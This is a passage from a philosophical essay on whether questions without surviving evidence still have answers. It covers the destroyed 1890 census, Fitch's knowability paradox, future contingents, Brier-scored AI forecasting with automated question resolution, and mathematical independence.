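So the experiments are a problem for anyone who wants to infer a theory directly from what people say, but they don't settle the main dispute, because they measure how people use words. Epistemicists and supervaluationists could agree about every answer anyone would ever give and still disagree about whether that usage fixes an exact line. Epistemicists expect people to talk as though there were no line, since nobody can tell where it is.

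The answer sheets also don't clearly separate ignorance from the absence of an answer. As Alxatib and Pelletier point out, a student who marks "can't tell" may mean that the statement is neither true nor false, or that it is one or the other and she doesn't know which. Adding a fourth box for something between "true" and "false" would not obviously help, because some students might then mark "true" only for extremely tall men and use the new box for men who are quite tall.

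## Destroyed evidence: does a fact survive the loss of its traces?

When a record has been destroyed, the evidence is missing, unlike when a student can't tell whether a man standing in front of her is tall. Hardly anyone doubts that there was an answer while the record existed. The June 1890 United States census is a good test of that confidence, because we know a great deal about how its records were destroyed.

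Enumerators filled in a separate schedule for each family, with questions including how many children each married woman had borne. Earlier censuses had required county clerks to keep all or part of the schedules, but this one did not, so the papers sent to Washington were presumably the only copies. *First in the Path of the Firemen* (Blake, 1996) traces what happened to them. In 1903 a clerk found them in "fairly good condition". By January 1921 they were on pine shelves in a basement, outside the fireproof vault, and when fire broke out there the firemen poured in twenty streams of water. The census director estimated that a quarter of the schedules were lost and half of the rest damaged, which would have left more than a third unharmed. But in December 1932 the Census Bureau listed all the remaining schedules as papers it no longer needed. The Librarian of Congress asked to keep nothing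 on the list, Congress authorised the destruction, and the Department of Commerce destroyed the schedules in 1934 or 1935.

Fragments with 6,160 names have since turned up, none from Kansas. Suppose a census taker visited a Kansas farmhouse in 1890 and wrote down how many children the farmer's wife had borne. What number did he write?

This is a different question from how many children she had. If a family was out, the enumerator could ask the nearest neighbour, and some entries were worse than hearsay: a grand jury indicted Minneapolis businessmen for allegedly adding more than 1,100 invented names. A family Bible might still tell us about the children. It would not tell us what the enumerator wrote, since he may have got it wrong. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* grants that other records can fill some of the gap, but calls the loss an "insurmountable obstacle" for many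 people tracing their families. (His 7 might also have looked so much like a 1 that it was a borderline case. Assume that he wrote clearly.)

Blake mentions a woman in Ohio who was certain the fire was part of a plot to cheat her family of an estate by destroying all proof that they were the heirs. She was probably wrong about the plot, but her complaint makes sense only if people can still be the rightful heirs after the proof has burned. Nearly everyone thinks about the past this way, so the view that there is no fact without possible evidence needs a strong argument here.

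### Peirce's buried secrets and Łukasiewicz's vanished past

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained a true opinion as one on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. He saw that this caused trouble for forgotten details of history, "the lost books of the ancients" and other "buried secrets". Investigators do not seem fated to agree about these, yet it sounds absurd to conclude that they are not real.

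Peirce replied that we are never entitled to call a clear question hopeless. Not long before he wrote, hardly anyone would have expected people to find out what the stars are made of, but they did so by analysing starlight. He thought no one could name a question that would still be open after a million years of inquiry. On this view, there is a fact about the Kansas number because a long enough investigation would find it.

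That answer works only if enough traces survive somewhere, and Peirce had no way of knowing that they always do. He also had trouble with a similar case in the same essay, a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything has ever pressed on it. In 1878 he thought that whether the diamond was hard was largely a matter of how we choose to talk. By 1905 he had changed his mind and held that it really was hard, because it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried. This later position is close to the ordinary view. He could use it to say that there was a fact about the number on the census page even if nobody read it, because anyone who had read the page would have found the number.

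The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted the consequence that Peirce tried to avoid in "On Determinism", a lecture he gave in 1922 as rector of the University of Warsaw. According to Simons (2014), in *Łukasiewicz and the Several Senses of Possibility*, it was not printed until 1961, after his death. The lecture is mainly about the freedom to act, and he had devised a logic with a third value, for what is merely possible, to make room for that freedom. Near the end he turns to the past, in a passage that Chlastawa (2011) quotes in full in *Indeterminizm Jana Łukasiewicza i jego słabości*. Łukasiewicz says that the only part of the future that is real today is what present causes already fix, and that we should likewise count as real only the part of the past that still has effects. In his view, if the effects of an event have run out so completely that even an omniscient mind could not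 infer it from what is happening now, we may not say that the event happened, only that it was possible.

He found this consoling. Everyone has moments of suffering and guilt that they would like to erase from reality as well as memory, and he thought the moments themselves would be gone once their last effects had disappeared, perhaps long after our deaths.

There is also an argument for this view, apart from the consolation it offers. If a statement about 1890 is true now, we can ask what makes it true now. The question is especially hard for presentists, who believe that only present things exist. *Hard presentism* (2020) describes their problem: if there is no past, how can there still be truths about it? Present traces are an obvious candidate, but where there are none, nothing seems left to make the number a 7 rather than an 8. Someone who thinks that the past is as real as the present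 can answer that the page as it was in 1890 makes the statement true. Some presentists say that "Caesar existed" is true because Caesar existed, and that this does not require him to exist. It is not obvious what is wrong with this reply, though it seems a little evasive.

The view is also less extreme than it sounds, because Łukasiewicz's condition is so hard to meet. The Kansas page may not meet it. Clerks punched its entries into cards and added them into totals, and the fire turned its paper and ink into particular quantities of ash and heat. If the laws of nature and the complete state of the world today together fix every earlier state, an omniscient mind could work backwards from today's state to the digit. In that case Łukasiewicz's condition is never met, and no past event drops out of reality.

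It has consequences only if the world really loses information. *The open past in an indeterministic physics* (2022) describes a toy model in which it does. Future events become determinate when their time comes, but information erased from the past never returns, so more and more of the past becomes open. The paper calls statements about the erased past "undecidable", meaning "fundamentally indeterminate". It does not claim that the model resembles any mechanism in nature. Even if the model did, the physics would show only that the present state no longer fixes the digit. The conclusion that there is no fact about the digit also requires the premise that the present must fix any fact about the past, which is the point in dispute.

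The British philosopher Michael Dummett also doubted whether a statement about the past could be true if no evidence for it could ever be available. His reasons had to do with meaning, and he was never fully comfortable with the conclusion.

### Would a reader in 1900 have settled it?

The realist replies that a reader in 1900 could have asked for the Kansas schedules and found the number. The Department of Commerce later destroyed the schedules, but that did not change what the enumerator had written. Woleński (2018), in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, distinguishes whether the past could have gone differently from whether it can be undone. King Casimir III of Poland could have had a son to succeed him, but what actually happened is irreversible. Likewise, the enumerator could have written a different number, but this gives no reason to think it unsettled which one he wrote.

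Appealing to an imaginary reader is a common way to explain what it means for a fact to be unknowable by accident. Medeiros (2017), in *The Contingent Unknowability of Facts and Its Relation with Informal, Epistemological Contexts*, makes this appeal part of a definition, which links an unknown fact to statements of the form "if these conditions had held, this person would know it". In one of his examples, a dying father tries to tell his son that he was an SS officer, but manages to say only that he has a secret. If the father had lived another minute, his son would have known.

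However, the reply is circular as a proof that the fact survives. If the conditional "If someone had read the page in 1900, she would have found a 7" is true, it is true because there was a 7 on the page. Anyone who doubts that there is still a fact about the digit will have the same doubt about the conditional. A doubter can grant that a reader would have found some digit but deny that there is a particular digit the reader would have found. Supervaluationists similarly say that there is a cut-off for "tall" but that no particular height is truly the cut-off.

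The imaginary reader is still useful because she shows what kind of question this is. A time traveller could answer it by looking at the Kansas page. Medeiros's question of when someone first used the Portuguese word *república* is a good contrast. He calls the answer unknowable in principle, since there is no objective way to decide which utterance was the first. Portuguese developed gradually from Latin, which already had *res publica*. But a time traveller who had heard every conversation in medieval Iberia still couldn't name the occasion, so it seems better to say that there is no fact of the matter than that the fact is hidden.

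The opponent also has to say when the fact stopped existing. In 1900 the enumerator knew what he had written and anyone could have checked it, so by Łukasiewicz's own standard there was a fact then. His view therefore implies that a statement somebody once knew to be true can stop being true. Chlastawa points out that this contradicts the beginning of the same lecture, where Łukasiewicz says it is intuitively right that whatever is true at one time is true at all later times. Woleński also reports, in *Absoluteness of Truth and the Lvov–Warsaw School*, that Łukasiewicz kept this principle and rejected only the principle that whatever is true now was true at all earlier times.

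A defender could drop the principle. The logician Stanisław Leśniewski provided a precedent of sorts in 1913, when he argued that either both principles hold or neither does (Woleński thinks that his proof needs further premises). But dropping the principle makes the view hard to illustrate. "The enumerator wrote a 7, and that is no longer a fact" cannot be true, because the second half denies what the first half says about the past. So nobody could give a correct example of a particular fact that has lapsed. This isn't a contradiction, but one would want some other strong reason to believe in a kind of event that can have no known instances.

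The consolation does not supply one. Chlastawa observes that good deeds would vanish along with bad ones, and that forgiving someone means accepting that he did wrong. He adds that Łukasiewicz was a devout Catholic, yet on this view a sinner at the Last Judgement could tell God that he had not committed the sin, and God would have to agree. These points make the doctrine unattractive, and awkward for Łukasiewicz in particular, but they do not show that it is false.

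### Fitch's proof that some truths are unknowable

There is also a purely logical argument against tying truth to possible evidence. It targets the principle that every truth could be known by someone at some time. The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963, having learned it from an anonymous referee in 1945. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* identifies the referee as Alonzo Church.

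The argument needs a truth that nobody ever knows. The digit from the farmhouse doesn't qualify, because the enumerator knew it. The total number of 7s on all the Kansas schedules is a better example, since presumably nobody ever counted them. The number was odd or it was even, so let P be whichever of those two statements is true. K*p* means "someone at some time knows that *p*", and ◊ means "it is possible that".

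1. Suppose that every truth could be known: if *p* is true, then ◊K*p*.
2. P is true and nobody ever knows it: P ∧ ¬KP.
3. Step 2 states a truth, so by step 1 someone could know it: ◊K(P ∧ ¬KP).
4. Imagine that someone does know it. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them, so she knows that P, and she also knows that nobody ever knows that P.
5. Whatever anyone knows is true. Therefore nobody ever knows that P.
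6. But she knows that P. This is a contradiction, and it came from the idea of knowledge alone, without any facts about Kansas. So it is impossible for anyone to know what step 2 states: ¬◊K(P ∧ ¬KP).
7. Step 6 contradicts step 3.

One of the first two steps must go. Anyone who keeps the first has to say that there are no truths like P, so that somebody at some time knows every truth there is, including the number of 7s in Kansas and the number of hairs on Caesar's head. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that some truths are unknowable in principle:

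$$\exists p\,(p\wedge\neg Kp)\;\vdash\;\exists p\,(p\wedge\neg\Diamond Kp)$$

The unknowable truth is the whole statement "P, and nobody ever knows that P". The proof does not show that P itself is unknowable. A clerk could have counted the 7s in 1900 and learned that P, but his counting would have made the whole statement false, so he could not have known it. Medeiros gives a version for one person. Suppose that 600 Spartans fought at Thermopylae and that a certain man doesn't know it. He can never know "there were 600, and I don't know that there were", but he could look up the number. Other people could know both that there were 600 and that he doesn't know it.

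So the proof refutes the principle in its most general form but leaves much of its appeal intact. The philosopher Neil Tennant has proposed repairing the principle by applying it only to statements that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes the troublesome statement and keeps P. This restriction looks ad hoc, but statements of this peculiar form are probably not what drew anyone to Peirce's view. The proof doesn't affect Łukasiewicz's view at all, because he asked what an omniscient mind could infer from the present, not what people could know.

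Another escape is to change the logic. In intuitionistic logic, the proof shows only that no truth goes unknown. Getting from there to the claim that every truth is known requires cancelling a double negation, which intuitionistic logic doesn't allow in general. An intuitionist can therefore say "not all truths are known" without contradicting herself. But she must also accept that a statement isn't true if nobody ever knows that it is. Nobody ever knows that the number of 7s was even, so it was not even. Nobody ever knows that it was not even, so it was not not even. To avoid this contradiction, she must deny that any statement remains undecided forever, and say only that not all statements are decided. That may be tolerable in mathematics, but it is very odd for a pile of paper in a basement, since it is unclear why the number of 7s should depend on whether anyone counted them.

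The philosopher Dorothy Edgington's reply returns to the reader in 1900. She distinguishes the situation in which someone knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. I may know now, for example, that I would be in pain if a dentist pulled my tooth. Similarly, someone in a merely possible history where a clerk did count might know that in our history the number was even and nobody ever found out. This person would know Fitch's statement without making it false, because they are not in the history it describes. But it is hard to see how they could single out our history from all the others that resemble it. They have never been here, and a description that distinguished it from the others would have to be unimaginably long.

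### When "lost" means "lost for now"

The day after the fire in 1921, a Census Bureau clerk told reporters that the 1890 records were sure to be ruined, because "there is no method of restoring the legibility of a water-soaked volume". The clerk was describing the methods of 1921. Conservators now freeze wet volumes and dry them in a vacuum, so much of what the firemen soaked might be readable today if the Department of Commerce had kept it.

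By contrast, some of the text in Peirce's "lost books of the ancients" has been recovered. When Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE, it turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal. Excavators found them in the 1750s, and many crumbled when people tried to unroll them. In recent years researchers have scanned unopened scrolls with X-rays and used software to trace the rolled-up layers and flatten them on a screen. The ink was harder to detect because both it and the burnt papyrus are largely carbon, so researchers trained machine-learning models to recognise the faint difference in texture where ink lies on the surface. In February 2024 the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest to read the scrolls, gave its grand prize to three researchers who had recovered more than 2,000 characters from one scroll, part of a philosophical work about pleasure.

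An old cipher can be unreadable even when every mark is legible, because the key is missing. In *Deciphering Mary Stuart's Lost Letters from 1578–1584*, Lasry, Biermann and Tomokiyo (2023) describe how they read more than fifty letters that the French national library had catalogued as Italian papers from the first half of the sixteenth century. A computer search recovered part of the key, and they worked out the rest by hand. The letters turned out to be from Mary, Queen of Scots, who sent them while she was a prisoner in England.

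These recoveries show how poor people are at judging which questions are closed. For centuries nobody who opened the volumes in Paris could say what Mary's letters contained, and it would have been easy to file the question under "unknowable". It had an answer all along, and the means of finding it were on the page. So a claim that nobody can find something out should come with a date and a list of the methods tried. (Answers that come to light late can also be used to check anyone who claimed to know them earlier, AI systems included.)

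Some losses, however, do not depend on method, and ciphers provide the clearest case. Suppose that a spy turns each letter of a message into a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25, and adds a secret number to each, starting again from 0 after 25. She picks the secret numbers at random, uses them once and burns them. The message that reaches us is QKR. If the secret numbers were 18, 6 and 25, she wrote YES. If they were 3, 10 and 19, she wrote NAY. Each three-letter message has exactly one set of secret numbers that would turn it into QKR, and all the sets were equally likely. Even a better codebreaker or a larger computer could therefore learn only the message's length from the surviving letters. Any other trace of the message would have to be elsewhere, such as in what the recipient did next.

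The recovered scrolls and letters cannot help decide between the realist and Łukasiewicz. Whatever anyone recovers had left a trace, so Łukasiewicz would also have counted it as a fact. No future discovery could count against him either, because nobody can discover something that left no trace.

The scrolls do make his view harder to believe, though. A scribe might have copied two of them on the same morning, and the eruption might have charred one and burned the other so thoroughly that nothing now depends on what was in it. Łukasiewicz would have to say that the scribe wrote definite words on the first, but that there is no longer any fact about which words he wrote on the second. The only relevant difference between the scrolls is how hot a fire burned years later. A presentist who thinks that all truth must rest on present things may accept even that, but she would do so for the sake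 of her theory of time.

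## The future: not yet known or not yet settled

Few philosophers share Łukasiewicz's doubts about past events whose traces are gone, but many agree with him that part of the future is not yet real. The census page in Kansas once had a definite number on it, but tomorrow has not happened, so it is less obvious that there is a fact about it for us to be ignorant of.

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle imagines one man saying that there will be a sea battle tomorrow and another saying that there will not. If every statement is either true or false, one of them is already right, and his prediction would have been true ten thousand years ago, whether or not anyone made it. Aristotle worried that if a prediction has always been true, the event must happen, which would leave nothing to chance and make deliberation pointless. He rejected that conclusion because we can see that deliberation affects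 what happens.

Aristotle's own solution is hard to make out. He says that a sea battle must either take place tomorrow or not, though neither outcome is necessary, and that one prediction may be more likely than the other without yet being true. *Temporal truth and bivalence* (Lopes dos Santos, 2023) reports that scholars have never agreed even on what the argument is. On the most natural reading, Aristotle gives up bivalence, but many commentators have thought that reading uncharitable.

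### From "already true" to "unavoidable"

The argument is easy to misstate by misplacing the word "must". It must be true that if a battle is going to happen, it happens. That doesn't mean a battle that is going to happen *must* happen, just as the fact that bachelors must be unmarried doesn't mean a bachelor must stay single.

A better version relies on the fact that nobody can change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* adapts it from the medieval logician Richard of Lavenham, who was writing about God's foreknowledge around 1380. Suppose that today is Monday:

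1. Either there will be a battle on Tuesday or there will be no battle on Tuesday.
2. If something is true about the past, nobody can now prevent it.
3. If there will be a battle on Tuesday, then it was true on Sunday that there would be a battle two days later.
4. So if there will be a battle, nobody can now prevent its having been true on Sunday that there would be one.
5. If nobody can prevent that, nobody can prevent the battle.
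6. So if there will be a battle, nobody can now prevent it.
7. By the same reasoning, if there will be no battle, nobody can now bring one about.
8. So either nobody can prevent a battle or nobody can bring one about.

Lavenham rejected step 2, as William of Ockham had earlier in the fourteenth century. Ockham accepted that nobody can change what is really about the past, but he held that "it was true on Sunday that there would be a battle on Tuesday" is only grammatically about Sunday. Similarly, a woman may have bought the winning raffle ticket on Sunday although the draw is on Tuesday. Nobody can undo the purchase, but whether the ticket wins still depends on the draw.

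Ockham's critics reply that if the prediction was true on Sunday, something must have made it true on Sunday, and nobody can change that now. The same demand makes trouble for presentists about the past. Ockham's followers reject it because they see nothing wrong with a truth that depends on what happens later. Other critics of the argument deny step 1 instead, so that on Monday it is neither true yet that there will be a battle nor true yet that there will be none.

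### Ten branches and one prediction

The rival views are easiest to compare on one diagram. In 1958 Saul Kripke, then 17, wrote to the logician Arthur Prior that if the future is open, time looks like a tree and not a line. Imagine a trunk for everything up to Monday. There it divides into ten branches, each a complete way for history to continue, and all equally likely. Seven have a sea battle on Tuesday and three have peace. On Monday a man called Jake says, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." (Jake comes from MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*.)

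For Ockham, one of the ten branches is already the actual future, so what Jake said is already true or false, depending on whether that branch contains a battle. The question has a determinate answer, but human beings can learn it only by waiting until Tuesday. "There will be a battle or there will not" is true because one of its two halves is true.

Philosophers call this privileged branch the "thin red line". MacFarlane objects that it does away with the open future, because God, looking at the whole tree, would see that only the red branch was still possible. An Ockhamist can answer that the other nine *will* not happen, which is weaker than saying that they *cannot*. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what makes one branch red on Monday, when nothing that has happened so far singles it out. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green, who coined the name, add that people also talk about what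 would follow if things went differently. Someone may say that a coin will land heads, but that if it landed tails, it would land tails again on the next toss. To make such remarks true or false, the Ockhamist needs red lines on branches that never happen.

Łukasiewicz gave Jake's prediction a third truth value, "undetermined". Under his rules, joining two undetermined statements with "or" gives another undetermined statement. "There will be a battle or there will not" is therefore undetermined, although Aristotle, whom he was interpreting, had said that it is already true. Fine's example of the pink and red blob showed that no rule using only the values of the parts can fix this problem. Any such rule that made Aristotle's statement true would also make "there will be a battle or there will be no storm" true, when it should be undetermined.

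Richmond Thomason's solution is to apply supervaluations to possible futures, as others apply them to the ways of making a vague word precise. A statement is true on Monday if it is true on all ten branches and false if it is false on all ten. Jake's prediction is neither, but "there will be a battle or there will not" is true because it is true on every branch.

On Tuesday the battle is under way, and Jake's shipmate Sally tells him that his prediction was right. It would be odd to correct her. MacFarlane concludes that the truth of what someone says depends on when we assess it as well as on when they said it. A prediction is true if it holds on every branch that runs through both moments. For people assessing Jake's prediction on Monday, all ten branches count, so it is neither true nor false. For Sally, only the branches with the battle count, so it is true. If there had been no battle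 on Tuesday, it would have been false for her.

The philosopher Gareth Evans had argued that views of this sort make no sense, because we judge an assertion correct or incorrect once and for all, and otherwise a speaker would not know what to aim at. MacFarlane compares assertion to rock-paper-scissors with several players, in which "rock" can beat one opponent and lose to another. He suggests that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it whenever someone gives good reason to doubt it. On Tuesday Jake can defend his prediction by pointing at the ships. But on Monday he would have to withdraw it if someone proved that the battle was not yet settled. This is awkward because people often predict things they know are not settled.

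*The Open Future* (Todd 2021) defends the view that all such predictions are false. Prior had favoured a similar view because he thought nothing could make a statement about a free choice true before the choice was made. On this account, "there will be a battle" means, in effect, that there is a battle on every branch, which is false, and "there will be no battle" is false for the same reason. Bivalence and excluded middle still hold, because "it is not the case that there will be a battle" is true. But "there will be a battle or there will be no battle" is false, because both of its parts are false.

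Aristotle said it is "impossible to defend" the claim that an event neither will nor will not take place, since tomorrow would then seem to bring neither. Todd can avoid that result because every branch has either a battle or peace on Tuesday, so "tomorrow will bring one or the other" is true, even though there is no particular one that tomorrow will bring. MacFarlane raises a harder problem in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, which is that Todd has to tell Sally that Jake's prediction was false even though the battle happened just as Jake said it would. Thomason's view does better here, because on Tuesday a supervaluationist can agree that what Jake said was true.

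Todd answers with an argument about omniscience, developed with Brian Rabern. If it is still open on Monday whether there will be a battle on Tuesday, an all-knowing God should be able to say on Monday that he does not expect one. But if a battle on Tuesday implies that there was going to be one, then once it happens God must say that he expected it all along, which contradicts what he said on Monday. Todd thinks the meaning of "will" should not rule out an omniscient being, so he rejects the implication. MacFarlane replies that God should decline to answer on Monday, because it is not yet settled what God believes. This reply is consistent, but it means that what someone believes today can depend on what happens tomorrow. MacFarlane also suggests that omniscience may cover only settled matters, just as theologians say that omnipotence covers only what is possible.

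### When the world itself is unsettled

One can also agree with Ockham that Jake's prediction is already either true or false, but add that it is unsettled which. In *Back to the Open Future*, Barnes and Cameron (2011) hold that the future is open because how things will turn out is metaphysically indeterminate. Barnes and Williams offer a general theory of such indeterminacy. On this kind of theory, as Pickup describes it, indeterminacy is unsettledness between precise candidates for how reality is.

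Here the ten branches are the candidates. Each either has a battle on Tuesday or does not, so whichever branch is actual, Jake's prediction is true or false, and "there will be a battle or there will not" is true. But it is unsettled which branch is actual. For Ockham, God could point to the red branch on Monday, whereas on this view it would be unsettled where God should point. According to Longenecker's *Future Ontology*, the indeterminacy extends to what exists. It is indeterminate whether there are any future events, which is different from denying that there are any.

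The theory has the same structure as the one Williams examines for vague words, but the indefiniteness has a different source. "Sea battle" is a vague phrase, and if two patrol boats exchange a few shots, that may be a borderline case. The navy could settle that by specifying how many ships must fire, but no definition would settle whether the fleets will meet. Barnes and Williams mention a rough test based on this contrast, which is whether any indefiniteness other than ignorance could remain if all the words were made exact. They allow that a case can have both sources. An example would be a skirmish that may or may not happen and may or may not count as a battle.

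MacFarlane finds Barnes and Williams's view intriguing but is not sure what "indeterminate" means in it. When a word is vague, he takes "there is no fact of the matter" to express indecision about where to draw a line. That can't explain indeterminacy about the future, since nobody decides which branch is actual. Barnes and Williams would reply that indeterminacy is basic, as some philosophers think possibility and tense are. Even so, it is hard to say how far their view differs from Thomason's, since neither singles out a branch and both make "there will be a battle or there will not" true.

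Gaskin, in *Future contingency and classical indeterminism*, finds the general strategy of keeping bivalence in ancient commentators on Aristotle, but thinks it suits the sea battle less well than it suits vagueness. Quantum mechanics raises another doubt. Given some natural assumptions, the Kochen–Specker theorem shows that the measurable quantities of some systems cannot all have definite values at once. If the world is unsettled in that way, there may be no fully precise candidates to choose between. *Modelling deep indeterminacy* therefore rebuilds the Barnes and Williams theory with incomplete, local situations in place of complete worlds. The sea battle does not need this change, because each of its branches is complete.

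### A forecast of 70 per cent that comes true

Suppose Jake had instead said on Monday that there was a 70 per cent chance of a battle, and the battle then took place. Would he have been correct when he spoke, or only later?

If he meant how strongly Monday's conditions favoured a battle, he was correct when he spoke, because seven of ten equally likely branches had a battle. All the views can agree on this. He would have been just as correct if Tuesday had been peaceful, so the battle does not show that his number was right.

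But forecasters usually also mean how confident they are *that there will be a battle*, and the views disagree about the status of that claim. Here is what each implies, given that the battle takes place:

| View | "There will be a battle", on Monday | "There will be a battle or there will be no battle", on Monday | Seen from Tuesday, was the prediction true when Jake made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
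| One branch is already actual | true, but nobody can know it yet | true | yes |
| Third truth value | undetermined | undetermined | no, it became true later |
| Truth on every branch | neither true nor false | true | no, though one can now say that what he said was true |
| Truth relative to assessment | neither, as assessed on Monday | true | yes, as assessed on Tuesday |
| All such predictions are false | false | false | no, it was false |
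| Unsettled world | true or false, but unsettled which | true | presumably yes, though this was unsettled on Monday |

Ockham's view makes sense of Jake's confidence most easily, because on that view Jake is 70 per cent sure of something that is already true or false. Thomason and MacFarlane have to say that he can be fairly confident of something that isn't yet true. That is unusual but coherent, because on their views he doesn't have to believe that it is false.

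Todd believes that the claim "It will rain tomorrow" is false, so it looks as though his confidence in it should be zero. He replies that the probability of rain tomorrow is different from the probability of the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Rain may be probable because of the way the weather is tending, even though the claim is false. MacFarlane objects that this turns "will probably" into an idiom, like "kick the bucket". People easily understand new combinations such as "it's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", which they could hardly have learned as idioms. He adds that confidence doesn't always track tendencies in the world. Someone who knows that a coin is biased, but not which way, may be 50 per cent confident of heads, even though she knows that the coin's real tendency is not 50 per cent. So Todd can explain what a weather forecaster means by a chance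 of rain, but he has not yet explained ordinary uncertainty about the future.

### Scoring AI forecasts after the event

The score for a forecast does not depend on what truth value, if any, the prediction had when it was made. A common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Jake's 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if there is a battle and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if there is peace. The calculation uses only the number he gave on Monday and what happened on Tuesday, and by Tuesday everyone in the table agrees that there is a battle.

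The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the chance of the event is *q*, the average score of a forecast *p* is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. On the ten branches, saying 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average and saying 60 per cent scores 0.22. A developer can therefore train an AI system to forecast by rewarding low scores once the outcomes are in, without deciding whether there was already a fact when the system answered. Waiting will not help with the man of 1.8 metres, who will be no clearer a case of "tall" next week.

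A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, though. When the battle happens, a reckless forecast of 99 per cent scores better than Jake's well-judged 70. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that telling a good 70 per cent forecast from a poor 60 per cent one requires outcomes on many questions. With the averages above, the gap of 0.01 would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions.

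Writing and checking so many questions is laborious, so Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch automated the job. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents kept only the questions that they rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and that they were very certain an AI agent could later resolve. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025. One was whether New Zealand would formally recognise the State of Palestine by the end of the year. In January 2026 three AI agents looked up each answer, and a fourth stepped in when they disagreed. About 29 per cent of the questions resolved as Yes.

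More capable models forecast better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. Answering 29 per cent to every question would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro also seemed to improve when given research on smaller, related questions. On a sample of 500 questions, its score fell from 0.141 to 0.132, though the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

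To check the automatic resolver's answers, an expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions by hand. The resolver had made four mistakes, so Bosse and colleagues estimate that it is right about 95 per cent of the time. The expert thought that three questions should have been annulled, which gives an estimate that about 96 per cent of the questions are well formed. Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate of about 4 per cent with a historical rate of about 8 per cent at Metaculus, which does not score annulled questions. But with only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, so it is not clear that the automated questions are better than those at Metaculus.

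The problem in all three cases was missing evidence. In one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and in the other two, the sources named in the question did not publish the required figures. None was a borderline case of a vague word, perhaps because the agents had already removed most of the ambiguous questions.

The resolver's mistakes matter more if developers use the outcomes for training, because a wrong answer then rewards the wrong forecast. The Gemini 3 Pro agents that did most of the resolving would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source, and they had trouble establishing that something obscure had *not* happened. They incorrectly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain executive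 orders. Bosse and colleagues point out that finding no search results about such additions does not show that there were none.

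## Mathematics: does unprovable mean unanswerable?

Answers in mathematics don't depend on evidence that can be lost or on future events. Mathematicians still face questions that they cannot answer, for two reasons that people often confuse. A question is *unsolved* if nobody has found a proof either way. A statement is *independent* of a set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Independence is always relative to particular axioms. The ones that matter most here are Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF gives ZFC, which is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

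A long failure to find a proof is poor evidence of independence. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of the primes in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

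### When an unprovable statement has to be true

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone can check a single case mechanically (for 100, 3 + 97 will do). Suppose somebody showed that the conjecture is independent of PA. It would then have to be true, as Charlie Silver of Smith College argued in an exchange with Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*. Spelled out, the argument is:

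1. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then some even number *n* is not the sum of two primes.
2. There are only finitely many ways to split *n* into two smaller numbers. For each of them, a finite calculation shows that at least one of the two numbers is not prime.
3. PA is strong enough for every calculation of this kind. So PA proves that *n* is not the sum of two primes, and therefore refutes the conjecture.
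4. So if the conjecture is false, PA refutes it. If PA cannot refute it, it is true.

Such a refutation would look like the proof that 27 is not the sum of two primes. Two odd primes add up to an even number, so one of them would have to be 2. The other would then be 25, which is not prime because it is 5 × 5. The number 27 is not a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which covers only even numbers.

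Nothing here depends on primes. If a computer can check for each number *n* whether it has some property *A*, then

$$\text{if } \forall n\,A(n) \text{ is false, then } \mathrm{PA}\vdash \neg\forall n\,A(n)$$

A statement of this form can be independent of PA only if it is true. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, which would have to use stronger axioms, would therefore also prove the conjecture.

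The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a claim about checking numbers one by one, but it has an equivalent that is. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it holds exactly if every whole number *n* from 1 upwards satisfies

$$\sigma(n)\le H_n+e^{H_n}\ln H_n$$

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n* and *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The divisors of 12 add up to 28, for example, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. If any number broke the inequality, a computation with enough decimal places would reveal it.

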